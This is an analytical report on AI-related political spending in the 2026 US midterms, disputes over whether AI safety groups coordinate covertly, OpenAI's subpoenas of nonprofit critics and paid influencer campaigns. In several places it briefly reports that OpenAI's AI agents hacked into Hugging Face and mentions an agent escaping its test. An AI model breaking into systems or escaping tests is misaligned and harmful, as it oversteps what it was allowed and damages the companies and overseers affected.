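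Public First launched a few months later to counter Leading the Future. It combines a 501(c)(4), Public First Action, with three super PACs, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026). Gage puts Anthropic's gifts to the nonprofit at $40 million. Dario Amodei personally gave the network $1 million, according to Sledge's *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026).

Sledge adds that Anthropic barred the nonprofit from spending Anthropic's donation on elections. But if the donation pays for staff and general advertising about AI, the network can spend less of other donors' money on those things and more of it on candidates.

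The Guardrails Alliance, a newer group, set out to make AI industry money a liability for any candidate who accepts it. It draws on tech workers and unions such as the American Federation of Teachers. Curi (2026) reported in *Guardrails Alliance launches push against AI-backed candidates* that the group would oppose both Democrats and Republicans in competitive districts. Some Democrats complained that this could elect Republicans who were less willing to regulate AI.

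Some donors on the safety side say they gave in response to the industry's fundraising. Jacob Eliosoff, who runs a cryptocurrency fund and is active in New York's effective altruism community, decided to give after seeing how much Leading the Future was raising. He feared that politicians would stop speaking about AI if a rich opponent might punish them for it, as he thought had happened with cryptocurrency in 2024.

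### Why the totals cannot simply be compared

Curi (2026), in *AI safety money floods into political races*, reported that safety groups and individual donors had spent $48 million on the 2026 races by mid-October. The figure includes gifts from researchers at AI companies. Curi does not say who made the count or whether it includes Public First. The article also reports that the Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC, and its sister nonprofit had raised $11.7 million, which is not a measure of their spending.

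The Campaign Legal Center, a nonprofit that wants stricter limits on election spending, gives a much larger figure in *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026). It reports that AI companies, executives and investors had given more than $180 million to super PACs and nonprofits before the midterms. That total includes Anthropic's gifts to the safety side and measures donations, while the $48 million measures spending, so the two figures can't be used to compare the industry's spending with the safety groups'.

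Suppose an AI company gives $20 million to a nonprofit that favours regulation. The nonprofit passes $12 million to a super PAC, which spends $9 million on advertisements. Industry gifts would total $20 million, and safety groups' election spending would total $9 million. Adding the two organisations' receipts would give $32 million, because the $12 million would be counted twice. Leading the Future made transfers of this kind in the second quarter of 2026, when it gave $10 million each to its Democratic and Republican arms.

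Public announcements can also be confusing. In April, Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) reported that Leading the Future and its affiliates said they had raised more than $140 million. By July their three super PACs had reported only $75.8 million, according to technology critic Molly White's newsletter, Citation Needed. The larger figure probably included promises and gifts to the network's nonprofit, Build American AI. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* describes the $140 million as "committed". At least one large promise fell through when Brockman cancelled a second gift of $25 million.

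Nonprofits make a complete count impossible. NOTUS explains that a nonprofit can run advertisements praising or attacking a candidate's record on AI and, if it avoids phrases such as "vote for" and "defeat", has to report only its yearly total to the tax authority. Both networks include such a nonprofit. Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026) reports that Public First Action and its PACs had raised more than $80 million by the end of June. The public can trace only part of that to particular donors.

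Even the recipients of the money can be hard to identify. The Campaign Legal Center accused Leading the Future's two party arms, in a complaint, of sending more than 90 percent of their spending through new Delaware companies with no public presence (Birnbaum, 2026). If the accusation is true, voters cannot tell which firms made the advertisements.

The table lists the main totals. Transformer's tracker, which Gage uses, covers spending that super PACs report to the Federal Election Commission, according to *About This Tracker*.

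| Total | What it covers | Source |
|---|---|---|
| More than $180 million | Gifts by AI companies, executives and investors, including Anthropic | Campaign Legal Center |
| $79 million | Spending by AI super PACs on 68 House and Senate seats | Stan, from White's tracker |
| $72.3 million | Reported super PAC spending, of which $27.9 million was pro-industry and $44.4 million pro-safety | Gage, from Transformer's tracker |
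| $48 million | Spending by safety groups and individual donors up to mid-October | Curi |
| More than $63 million | Public First's spending, by its own count | NDTV Profit |
| At least $54 million | Leading the Future's spending | NDTV Profit |

Transformer's tracker allows a good comparison because it uses the same method for both sides. It shows that the safety side and its populist allies spent about 60 percent more than the pro-industry super PACs. NDTV Profit's figures also put Public First ahead, but by a much smaller margin, and one of those figures comes from Public First itself. The safety side therefore probably spent more on the elections than its direct opponents.

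But it did not necessarily have more political money overall. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reports that Andreessen and Horowitz gave $116 million over the cycle, mostly to help Republicans, so well over half went to causes other than Leading the Future. Half of the Brockmans' $50 million went to President Trump's super PAC. The Brennan Center reports that Google, Amazon, Meta and Nvidia had each given $1 million to Trump's inauguration. Meta also had a separate election effort. None of this money was solely about AI, but all of it could buy goodwill in a White House that decides AI policy.

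### The Bores race

The two networks fought hardest in June, in the Democratic primary for a House seat in Manhattan. One candidate, Alex Bores, was a state legislator who had co-written New York's RAISE Act. According to Stan, Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Sledge put the two networks' spending on the race at $21.3 million, and Fortune (2026) put it at $27 million. Fortune's figure may include spending by allied groups, such as one financed by employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and the trading firm Jane Street.

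Leading the Future had opposed Bores, an author of an AI safety law. He lost to Micah Lasher, who also supported regulation and had campaigned on AI safety. In his victory speech, Lasher told the AI companies that he would not be "taking my cues from either of you".

Encode's Nathan Calvin argued in Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) that the attacks had helped Bores. He said that Bores was polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved, and that the backlash brought him within a few thousand votes of winning. This is plausible, but Public First's $15 million was helping Bores during the same months, and nobody can separate the two effects.

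Leading the Future also lost support because of the win. Brockman cancelled his second gift partly because OpenAI's employees revolted. In October Ron Conway, the network's only named Democratic donor, said through a spokesperson that he would not give again.

### The November results

Leading the Future backed 48 candidates for Congress, and 41 (85 percent) had won by the time NDTV Profit reported the results, with two races still uncalled. Public First backed 17, of whom ten (59 percent) won. Leading the Future mostly chose candidates who were going to win anyway, so its higher success rate does not show that it was more effective. Sledge calculated shortly before the election that only 5 percent of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races.

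By Gage's count, Leading the Future's network entered three competitive races in November and lost all of them. Its largest loss was in South Carolina, where Darline Graham, a Republican whose opponent called her "Data Center Darline", lost a Senate seat in a state that Trump had won by 18 points. Sources differ on how much was spent on her behalf, giving figures of $3.2 million, $4.1 million and $4.8 million.

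The Democrats Public First backed won, including Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047, and Manny Rutinel, who helped write Colorado's AI law, but most of the Republicans it backed lost. The Guardrails Alliance and an allied group, Tomorrow Together, opposed a total of ten candidates in November, all of whom lost.

Most of those ten candidates were Republicans, and Democrats gained more than 40 House seats that night. A national swing of that size would have beaten many of them without the safety groups' money. The swing does not so easily explain the defeat of Jimmy Gomez, a Los Angeles Democrat whom the Guardrails Alliance opposed, but one race is weak evidence that the money made a difference.

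There is better evidence that voters are hostile to AI than that anyone's spending had an effect. In NBC's exit poll, 56 percent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. Voters decided against data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) also credits anger over data centres with helping Democrats to win. But many of these voters were worried about electricity bills and jobs, so the results are weak evidence that they want a treaty on superintelligence.

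White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, argues that most of the money in competitive races backed losers. That is a fair verdict on the elections, but donors can hope for more than election wins. A senator in a safe seat may still take a donor's calls, and opponents of a bill need fewer allies than its supporters, who have to get it through both houses and past the president. Leading the Future's spokesman pointed out that AI regulation needs 60 votes in the Senate. The network still had more than $20 million and said it was planning for 2028.

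However, the network cannot count on the politicians it helped to support its donors' positions. It spent more than $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, who won the governorship of Florida and then came out in favour of state AI regulations that the donors oppose.

### What happens when the employees get rich

AI safety groups may soon have far more money. OpenAI and Anthropic are preparing to go public, which would make many of their employees very rich, and some of those employees care a great deal about AI safety. If 1,000 of them gave $1 million each, that would be $1 billion, more than five times the Campaign Legal Center's count for the whole industry.

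In *The Flood*, Anton Leicht argues that this could harm the cause. Leicht writes that only a few safety groups in Washington have experienced lobbyists and a reputable super PAC, so most of the new money would go to them. Those groups agree on tactics. They expect better terms if they wait, and they have allied themselves with unions, child-safety groups and populists who would never accept preemption in exchange for frontier safety rules. A politician who wanted to make that trade would find no donor to support it.

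Leicht's main example is the advertising that Americans for Responsible Innovation, which has ties to Public First, aimed at Lori Trahan over the June draft of the Great American AI Act. He says that the advertisements did not mention the draft's safety provisions and that one ended with pictures of a candlelight vigil for dead children. He fears other politicians will conclude that proposing nothing is safer. He also expects large, visible spending by a narrow group to make opponents organise and leave the public suspicious of the whole subject.

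The later history of Trahan's bill is a strong argument against Leicht, since each new version would preempt less state law than the one before. Waiting seems to have improved the terms, as the groups had predicted, and they might have ended up with worse ones if a rival donor had rewarded Trahan for the June text. Leicht calls their tactics reasonable and objects mainly that everyone has made the same bet. That objection still has some force, because none of the better versions has become law.

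The Guardrails Alliance, Tomorrow Together and several smaller committees have also joined the field since the spring. They are even more hostile to the industry than Public First is, so they are not the deal-makers Leicht wants. Donors who favour a compromise would have to build their own organisation.

His prediction of a backlash has partly come true. Lasher rejected both sides' money in the same sentence, and Curi reports that Trump's allies have begun attacking Anthropic and safety advocates with ties to effective altruism. But so far, accepting the industry's money has been riskier for candidates than accepting the safety groups' money.

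## Are these groups an advocacy network or neutral experts?

In the autumn of 2026, critics attacked safety advocates over more than their money. Dossier's *The AI Doomers Have Awakened a Sleeping Giant* accused them of posing as "mere neutral experts" while pursuing a political project to control AI. Critics who make this accusation usually combine four claims: the groups share funders, they coordinate, they hide it, and so nobody should believe what they say about AI. Any of these could be true while the others are false.

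### What each claim would take to prove

Grant records and donors' announcements show that several groups in this field share funders.

Coordination means that groups agree on what to do and when. The best evidence would be messages, shared drafts or an admission from a participant. Similar behaviour is much weaker evidence, because two groups that want the same law will often do the same things without speaking to each other.

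A critic can prove concealment only by showing that somebody denied or disguised a tie that the audience would have wanted to know about. A charity does not misrepresent itself by keeping its donors' names private, which US law allows. Some campaigners have come closer to misrepresenting themselves, notably Team Human, which plays down the role of the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), and FLI, whose advertisements gave no indication that it wants to prohibit superintelligence.

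The claim about reliability is about AI rather than the groups, so a critic has to check the groups' findings. Funding still affects how much weight their agreement deserves. If one foundation funds ten research groups and chooses only groups that already share its fears, their agreement is closer to one opinion than to ten, though each group's report may be accurate.

### The Stanford Review's allegation

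In October 2026 The Stanford Review, a student newspaper, alleged a "premeditated effort" by effective altruists to win public support for a government-mandated slowdown. Its account begins in July, when OpenAI disclosed that its agents had hacked Hugging Face, and continues with the employees' letter a week later. In August two nonprofits published an investigation of the hack: METR, which measures how much AI systems can do on their own, and Redwood Research, which studies how to control AI systems that people cannot trust. In September Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and Dario Amodei published his essay.

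The article's evidence is of three kinds, which support very different conclusions.

| Kind of evidence | Examples | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Documented support | Guidelight and Encode helped with the employees' letter; FLI and the Survival and Flourishing Fund finance Encode; both also finance Redwood, as does Coefficient Giving | Shared funders, and open cooperation on one letter |
| Association | Accounts on an effective altruism forum, past jobs, a marriage, a former relationship | Many of these people know each other and probably hold similar views |
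| Timing | A newspaper interview 18 minutes before Coxon's thread; three early reposts | Somebody planned the publicity for his resignation |

The documented support is the strongest part of the article, but the most important piece of it was already public, since Reuters had named both nonprofits in its coverage of the letter. Redwood's funding is more useful to know, because readers who saw the August report described as independent could reasonably have assumed it was independent of the safety movement as well as of OpenAI. Ajeya Cotra, who co-wrote the report, had previously worked at Coefficient Giving.

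The associations are weaker. Page Hedley, who helps lead Guidelight, has had an account on the forum since 2015 and spoke at an effective altruism conference in 2016. He was also a director at Longview Philanthropy, which received $17.9 million from FTX's charitable foundation, but he joined Longview in 2024, after FTX collapsed in 2022. Steven Adler, Guidelight's other leader, gave to a political committee funded mostly by Public First, which is funded mostly by Anthropic. That shows that Adler and Anthropic supported the same politics in the spring.

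The article also omits that, according to Lawfare, Hedley co-wrote a public letter urging state attorneys general to stop OpenAI's planned restructuring. This complicates the article's account because it made Hedley an unlikely partner for OpenAI, which helped shape the wording of the July letter.

Chains of connections like these are easy to build. The investor Peter Thiel co-founded The Stanford Review in 1987 and was later a large early donor to MIRI, so the article's method would also place the newspaper in the network the article describes.

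### Where the article is wrong

Jaan Tallinn co-founded the Future of Life Institute and sits on its board, but Max Tegmark is its president and Anthony Aguirre its executive director, as Field (2025) reported in *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI — then the subpoenas came*. The Stanford Review wrongly says that Tallinn leads the institute, which makes the network look more centralised than it is, because he is also behind the Survival and Flourishing Fund.

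The article makes a more serious error about *Pacing the Frontier*. It describes the letter as a call for the government to slow down automated AI development, but the signers asked for help building the tools needed for a slowdown. A mandated slowdown was the supposed purpose of the whole plan, so this misreading adds a motive that is not in the letter. The article also claims signatures from every frontier developer in the United States, although Elon Musk did not sign.

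The article presents the FRONTIER Act as part of Congress's response to the hack, and notes that Jay Obernolte had accepted donations from Anthropic. But he and Lori Trahan had published the first draft on 4 June, nearly seven weeks before OpenAI's disclosure. Companies may not give directly to candidates for Congress, so a listed "donation from Anthropic" normally means gifts from its employees or from a committee they fund. The bill would also preempt state laws, which made it less valuable to safety groups. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI #179 Part 2*, was reluctant to accept permanent preemption without getting a lot in return.

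### The interview published 18 minutes early

The Wall Street Journal published an interview with Coxon 18 minutes before he posted his resignation thread on 8 September. Three people, including Nathan Calvin of Encode and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, shared the thread within 15 minutes, although Coxon's account was less than a week old and had no followers.

A newspaper cannot produce an interview like that in 18 minutes, because a reporter has to speak to the source, confirm that he worked where he says he did and ask his employer for comment. Sources therefore often talk to a reporter in advance under an embargo, as do organisers of open letters, scientific journals and companies launching products. A small gap between the story and the announcement is normal.

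It still shows that Coxon's announcement was planned, so viewers who took the thread for one man's sudden outburst were mistaken. He or someone helping him prepared an account and gave a newspaper early access. Calvin and Kokotajlo probably knew the thread was coming, though they may instead have looked for him after reading the Journal's story, which had been online for at most 33 minutes.

But a planned resignation does not prove that there was a larger plan running from July to September. Proving that would require messages connecting Coxon with the letter's organisers, the investigators or Amodei, and The Stanford Review cites none. The plan also could not have begun with the hack unless campaigners controlled OpenAI's agents. The article itself calls the hack a "standalone cybersecurity incident" that effective altruists then exploited. Campaigners commonly take advantage of events they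 did not cause.

The network also doesn't easily explain how far the thread spread. Fortune (2026) reported that it passed 100 million views within days. Jan Leike's similar post on leaving OpenAI in May 2024 got 6.1 million, and Mrinank Sharma's on leaving Anthropic in February 2026 got about one million in its first two days. The same organisations and donors were around for all three. Better publicity may account for some of the difference, but the public had also been hearing for weeks about AI agents that broke into a real company.

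### The comparison with disinformation experts

The Foundation for Freedom Online's *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026) makes another version of the accusation, presenting AI safety as a successor to the study of online disinformation. It argues that experts who claimed to care only about safety used government ties and media pressure to gain power over social media, and that similar people now want to oversee AI. The foundation campaigns against online censorship, and its founder served in the first Trump administration.

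Its main example of somebody who made this move is Aviv Ovadya. In 2021 he sent Facebook's Oversight Board a list of alternatives to either restoring or banning Donald Trump's account. For instance, Facebook could delay his posts by seven days, or make users pass a comprehension test before they saw a post that broke the rules. Two years later OpenAI put Ovadya on a committee advising on ten $100,000 grants for experiments in public participation in AI rules. He links the two fields, but he has had no visible part in the letters, bills or treaty campaigns described so far, and his case alone doesn't show that many people moved from one field to the other.

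The foundation also objects that METR's chief executive has supported open borders and that METR works with RAND, a research organisation that gets more than half its money from the federal government. Her views on immigration have no bearing on whether METR measures AI agents correctly. RAND's funding would matter if the government wanted a particular result, but the Trump administration has mostly dismissed the danger from AI.

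Dossier's *The 'Trust and Safety' Regime Wants Its Power Back* gives a better example. Shaunna Thomas, who runs the Guardrails Alliance, wrote in November 2025 that technology billionaires had dismantled the "trust and safety" teams that moderated social media, and she called for democratic regulation. So some people who want AI regulated also want stricter moderation. But her group spends money to defeat candidates, so people are unlikely to mistake it for a neutral research group.

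The comparison is most useful as a warning about evaluators' conflicts of interest. As the foundation points out, investors in AI companies also support organisations that assess those companies, and the people who define the danger are candidates to become its official evaluators. Tallinn, for example, was an early investor in Anthropic and also funds safety groups. These conflicts would exist even if every evaluator were honest.

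The two fields differ in how easily outsiders can check the experts. Readers' judgments about whether a politician's post is misleading often depend on their politics, while outsiders can use computer logs to check whether an AI agent entered a company's network. The comparison would be much stronger if safety rules covered the political opinions that chatbots express, but the frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois do not.

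### Regulatory capture and the people who resign

In October 2025, David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of using fear to pursue regulatory capture and blamed it for the rush of state AI laws. Critics had suspected the executives who signed the 2023 extinction statement of the same thing. Anthropic's support for California's SB 53 fits his accusation, as do its later gifts to Public First. But SB 53's main duties fall on large developers such as Anthropic, and a company hoping to keep small rivals out would want the reverse.

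Leicht gives a political reason why Sacks attacked effective altruists so often, even though unions and child-safety campaigners were more hostile to technology. No elected Republicans were effective altruists, so Sacks could attack effective altruists safely. If he had dismissed worries about jobs or children in the same way, he would have started a fight inside his own party. Leicht adds that the safety movement had earned some of the hostility through its mistakes and hasty alliances.

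The best evidence that warnings about AI are not a marketing ploy comes from people who quit AI companies. Zvi Mowshowitz notes that employees at these companies rarely discuss extinction in public, mostly because of pressure from colleagues and sometimes because they lack permission, especially at Anthropic. The most worried employees often have to resign before they can speak freely. Robert O'Callahan left Google because his team was designing chips to make AI faster and cheaper, and he thought AI was already advancing too fast. A company using fear as advertising would keep such people on staff and encourage them to talk. Coxon's attack on Anthropic also makes little sense as advertising for the company.

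Mowshowitz is an AI safety advocate, and by 2026 the evidence was more mixed than he suggests. Hundreds of Anthropic employees and their chief executive signed *Pacing the Frontier*, so the company did not suppress every warning.

OpenAI's and Google's opposition to SB 1047 is also evidence against the idea that the companies welcome regulation, though they may still hope for rules that would hurt their rivals more. The resignations are evidence only about the companies, and do not show whether outside groups helped the people who resigned reach an audience.

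### OpenAI's subpoenas

In 2025, OpenAI suspected that Elon Musk might secretly be behind some of the nonprofits opposing its conversion into a for-profit business. Musk was suing to stop the conversion and, according to Fortune (2026), wanted $150 billion in damages paid into a charitable trust. OpenAI used the lawsuit to send nonprofits subpoenas, which are legal orders to hand over documents. NBC News counted at least seven recipients by mid-October, including Encode, the Future of Life Institute, the campaign group Ekō and the San Francisco Foundation (*OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits*, 2025).

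The Midas Project, a watchdog for AI companies, was probably the smallest. Its founder, Tyler Johnston, was its only employee, and it had taken in less than $75,000 the year before. OpenAI wanted the name of every donor, with dates and amounts, and all the group's documents about OpenAI's structure. According to The Decoder, OpenAI also demanded Johnston's communications with journalists, lawmakers, former OpenAI employees and other advocacy groups.

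OpenAI asked Encode about any role Musk had played in founding the group, and about any messages with him or Meta's Mark Zuckerberg. It also asked for all documents about SB 53, the California bill Encode was then sponsoring, and the bill's "potential impact on OpenAI". OpenAI reportedly asked another recipient, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, for its documents on SB 1047.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said Encode had filed a brief in Musk's case opposing OpenAI's conversion. The other groups also seemed to oppose the conversion, and Musk could in theory have backed them. OpenAI's lawyer Ann O'Leary described the aim as exposing conflicts of interest, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI alleges advocacy groups may be funded by competitors worth billions*.

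The suspicion had a factual basis for one recipient, Encode, which has received funding from the Future of Life Institute, to which Musk had earlier been a major donor. OpenAI could fairly have asked whether any of Musk's money had reached its critics, but it did not need Encode's lobbying records on a state bill to find out. Representatives of the San Francisco Foundation had told OpenAI months earlier that they had no relationship with Musk.

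Calvin said that the documents about Musk and Zuckerberg did not exist. Johnston said he would have answered a simple question about Musk's money with "man I wish". According to Landymore's *OpenAI Representatives Are Going to Critics' Houses With Threats and Demands*, Kwon remarked that The Midas Project had "suddenly" formed around the time Musk sued, and Johnston replied in October 2025 that it was 19 months old. That means it started in about March 2024, within weeks of Musk's first lawsuit, so Kwon was right about the timing, but he offered no evidence of a payment.

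Encode objected to the subpoena and OpenAI never replied, according to Calvin's account in Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #15*. Johnston's legal advisers told him he did not have to produce everything. Koenig (2025), in *OpenAI Denied Discovery On Musk's Buy Offer, Meta's Role*, reported that a magistrate judge blocked OpenAI from inquiring further into Musk's $97.4 billion offer for the company and any part Meta had played in it. OpenAI completed its restructuring in October 2025. In May 2026, a jury found that Musk had sued too late, and the judge dismissed his claims, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026).

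The subpoenas burdened even groups that handed over little. Encode, which had three staff, found lawyers who worked for free, and Calvin thought this saved it thousands or tens of thousands of dollars. Johnston tried to buy legal insurance, but every insurer refused him, at least one of them because of the dispute. James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, told Field that it was "really hard" to see how the requests were relevant, and that OpenAI could have shown good faith by offering to pay the groups' legal fees. Joshua Achiam, who led OpenAI's work on keeping to its mission, wrote that "this doesn't seem great" and that saying so was possibly a risk to his whole career.

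OpenAI may have believed there was a conspiracy, but its requests covered far more than Musk's money. They would have given it confidential information about its critics, its former employees and the legislators trying to regulate it.

### Who was behind the backlash

A year later, in September 2026, Johnston (2026) made a similar accusation against the other side in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* He examined posts on X that attacked safety advocates after Coxon resigned. Using AI tools and keyword searches, he collected more than 10,000 posts, picked out dozens of accounts spreading the message, and sorted their posts into nine lines of attack, which included calling effective altruism a "doomer cult", linking AI safety to the "woke left" and criticising METR. Each line of attack became much more common after the resignation.

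Many of the busiest accounts had ties to the White House, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, or political groups such as Leading the Future and Innovation Council Action. Others belonged to commentators with no known links to the industry, including a few on the left who dismiss fears of AI as hype. Johnston concluded that the accusation of running a concerted campaign applied to the accusers as much as to their targets.

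Johnston's evidence has some of the same faults as The Stanford Review's. One would also expect a sudden rise in posts from independent critics after the biggest AI story of the year. He chose accounts because they were promoting the message, so his sample cannot show what share of all criticism came from the industry. One of the nine lines, that existing liability law can substitute for new regulation, is an ordinary policy argument. He also has a stake in the dispute. Model Republic, which published the analysis, is linked to The Midas Project, and OpenAI had subpoenaed him.

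Johnston concedes that many well-funded groups promote warnings about AI and that any powerful interest group deserves scepticism. But he shows that several of the people who most loudly accuse others of being paid advocates work for advocacy organisations themselves.

A later Model Republic investigation, *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?*, published in November, produced harder evidence. Philip Dowdell traced links in influencers' posts. The links took readers briefly through a tracking address that recorded the influencer and the campaign, then on to the article. Dowdell connected the tracking address to Urban Legend, a marketing company that pays influencers for clicks and other actions. Some of the final web addresses contained the company's name.

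He found at least two dozen campaigns about AI and more than 80 influencers who had probably received money, mostly without telling their followers. Some of the articles they promoted attacked "AI doomers", others called Anthropic and OpenAI "woke", and three favoured caution about AI. One post carried an advertising label and named Build American AI, the nonprofit linked to Leading the Future. Other campaigns promoted articles by Jordan Schachtel, a senior policy adviser to Innovation Council Action, which Dowdell links to Sacks. Schachtel also writes Dossier, which accused safety advocates of posing as neutral experts.

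Tracking links are much better evidence of paid promotion than shared opinions or the timing of a post, because an unpaid supporter has no reason to use them. They are weaker evidence of who the client is. Urban Legend declined to comment, and for most of the campaigns nobody outside the company knows who paid.

### When researchers also campaign

ControlAI, PauseAI and MIRI openly say what they want governments to do, so the charge of false neutrality hardly applies to them. It matters more for organisations that ask people to trust their research. CAIS does research, while its sister organisation lobbies for bills. Palisade Research runs experiments on dangerous AI behaviour and has also released interviews in which current and former AI company employees give their personal views on extinction. According to Zvi Mowshowitz, the five witnesses at a US Senate subcommittee hearing on rogue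 AI in the autumn of 2026 included the president of METR, the head of the testing organisation Apollo Research, and Kokotajlo. Senators rely on such people to explain the technology as well as to recommend laws.

American physicists also acted as both experts and advocates in the 1950s and early 1960s, when many of them campaigned for a ban on nuclear tests. According to a historical account quoted in a reader's comment on an essay by Leicht, they relied on their scientific authority to argue for the ban. Edward Teller, a principal designer of the hydrogen bomb, and other physicists with equally good credentials then questioned whether a ban was feasible or worth having. The dispute weakened the case for the ban and damaged scientists' image as objective experts. The Senate still approved a treaty in 1963, by 80 votes to 19, but the treaty allowed underground tests to continue.

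The trouble was partly that the physicists were answering two questions at once. Physics can determine whether instruments can detect an underground test, but whether a ban is worth the risk that the other side cheats also depends on politics and on how much risk people will accept. When the same witness answers both questions, a senator cannot easily tell which claims rest on physics alone. AI researchers have the same problem when they move from describing how an agent escaped its test to recommending that the world slow down.

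According to the historical account, scientists had to accept nuclear deterrence before officials would listen to them. AI safety advocates have been similarly tempted to present their concerns as national security issues. Leicht warned that if an "AI safety" expert known to Congress returns as an "AI security" expert, they will need to explain the difference, and their explanation can't be that security appeals to Republicans.

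Staying out of politics has drawbacks too. A researcher who finds good evidence of a serious danger and says nothing about remedies leaves the subject to people who know less or have more to gain. Doctors who learned that smoking causes lung cancer were right to campaign against it, and doing so did little harm to their credibility in the long run because researchers in other countries kept finding the same thing. Open advocacy also lets readers take the speaker's views into account, whereas a researcher who claims to have no views may hold the same ones without readers knowing.

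Disclosure is the simplest of several steps research groups can take to make their findings easier to trust. A report on an AI incident should name the organisation's funders and any earlier jobs that might affect the authors' judgement, such as Cotra's time at a foundation that supports Redwood. Disclosure helps readers see where to be careful, but it doesn't correct a biased result.

Readers can more easily see who is speaking when separate organisations do the research and the lobbying, though this helps less if the same people run both. A group could go further by giving its researchers the right to publish reassuring results without its lobbyists' approval.

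Pre-registration, which Social Change Lab used for its test of campaign messages, also guards against selective reporting of safety tests. If a group runs 20 independent tests on a harmless model, each with a 5 percent chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 64 percent. Publishing only the alarming result would make the model look dangerous, but if the group had announced all 20 tests in advance, readers would know about the other 19.

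The strongest safeguard is replication by people who do not depend on the same donors. The evidence on the Hugging Face hack comes fairly close to this standard. OpenAI disclosed the incident and published its own report, despite a strong incentive to play it down. California's attorney general has since demanded information from OpenAI, and the Federal Trade Commission is investigating both OpenAI and Anthropic. Neither authority needs money from AI safety foundations, and both can compel companies to produce documents. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, one of the groups OpenAI subpoenaed in 2025, is now suing OpenAI over the hack. If the case goes ahead, the group's lawyers will be able to request OpenAI's records.
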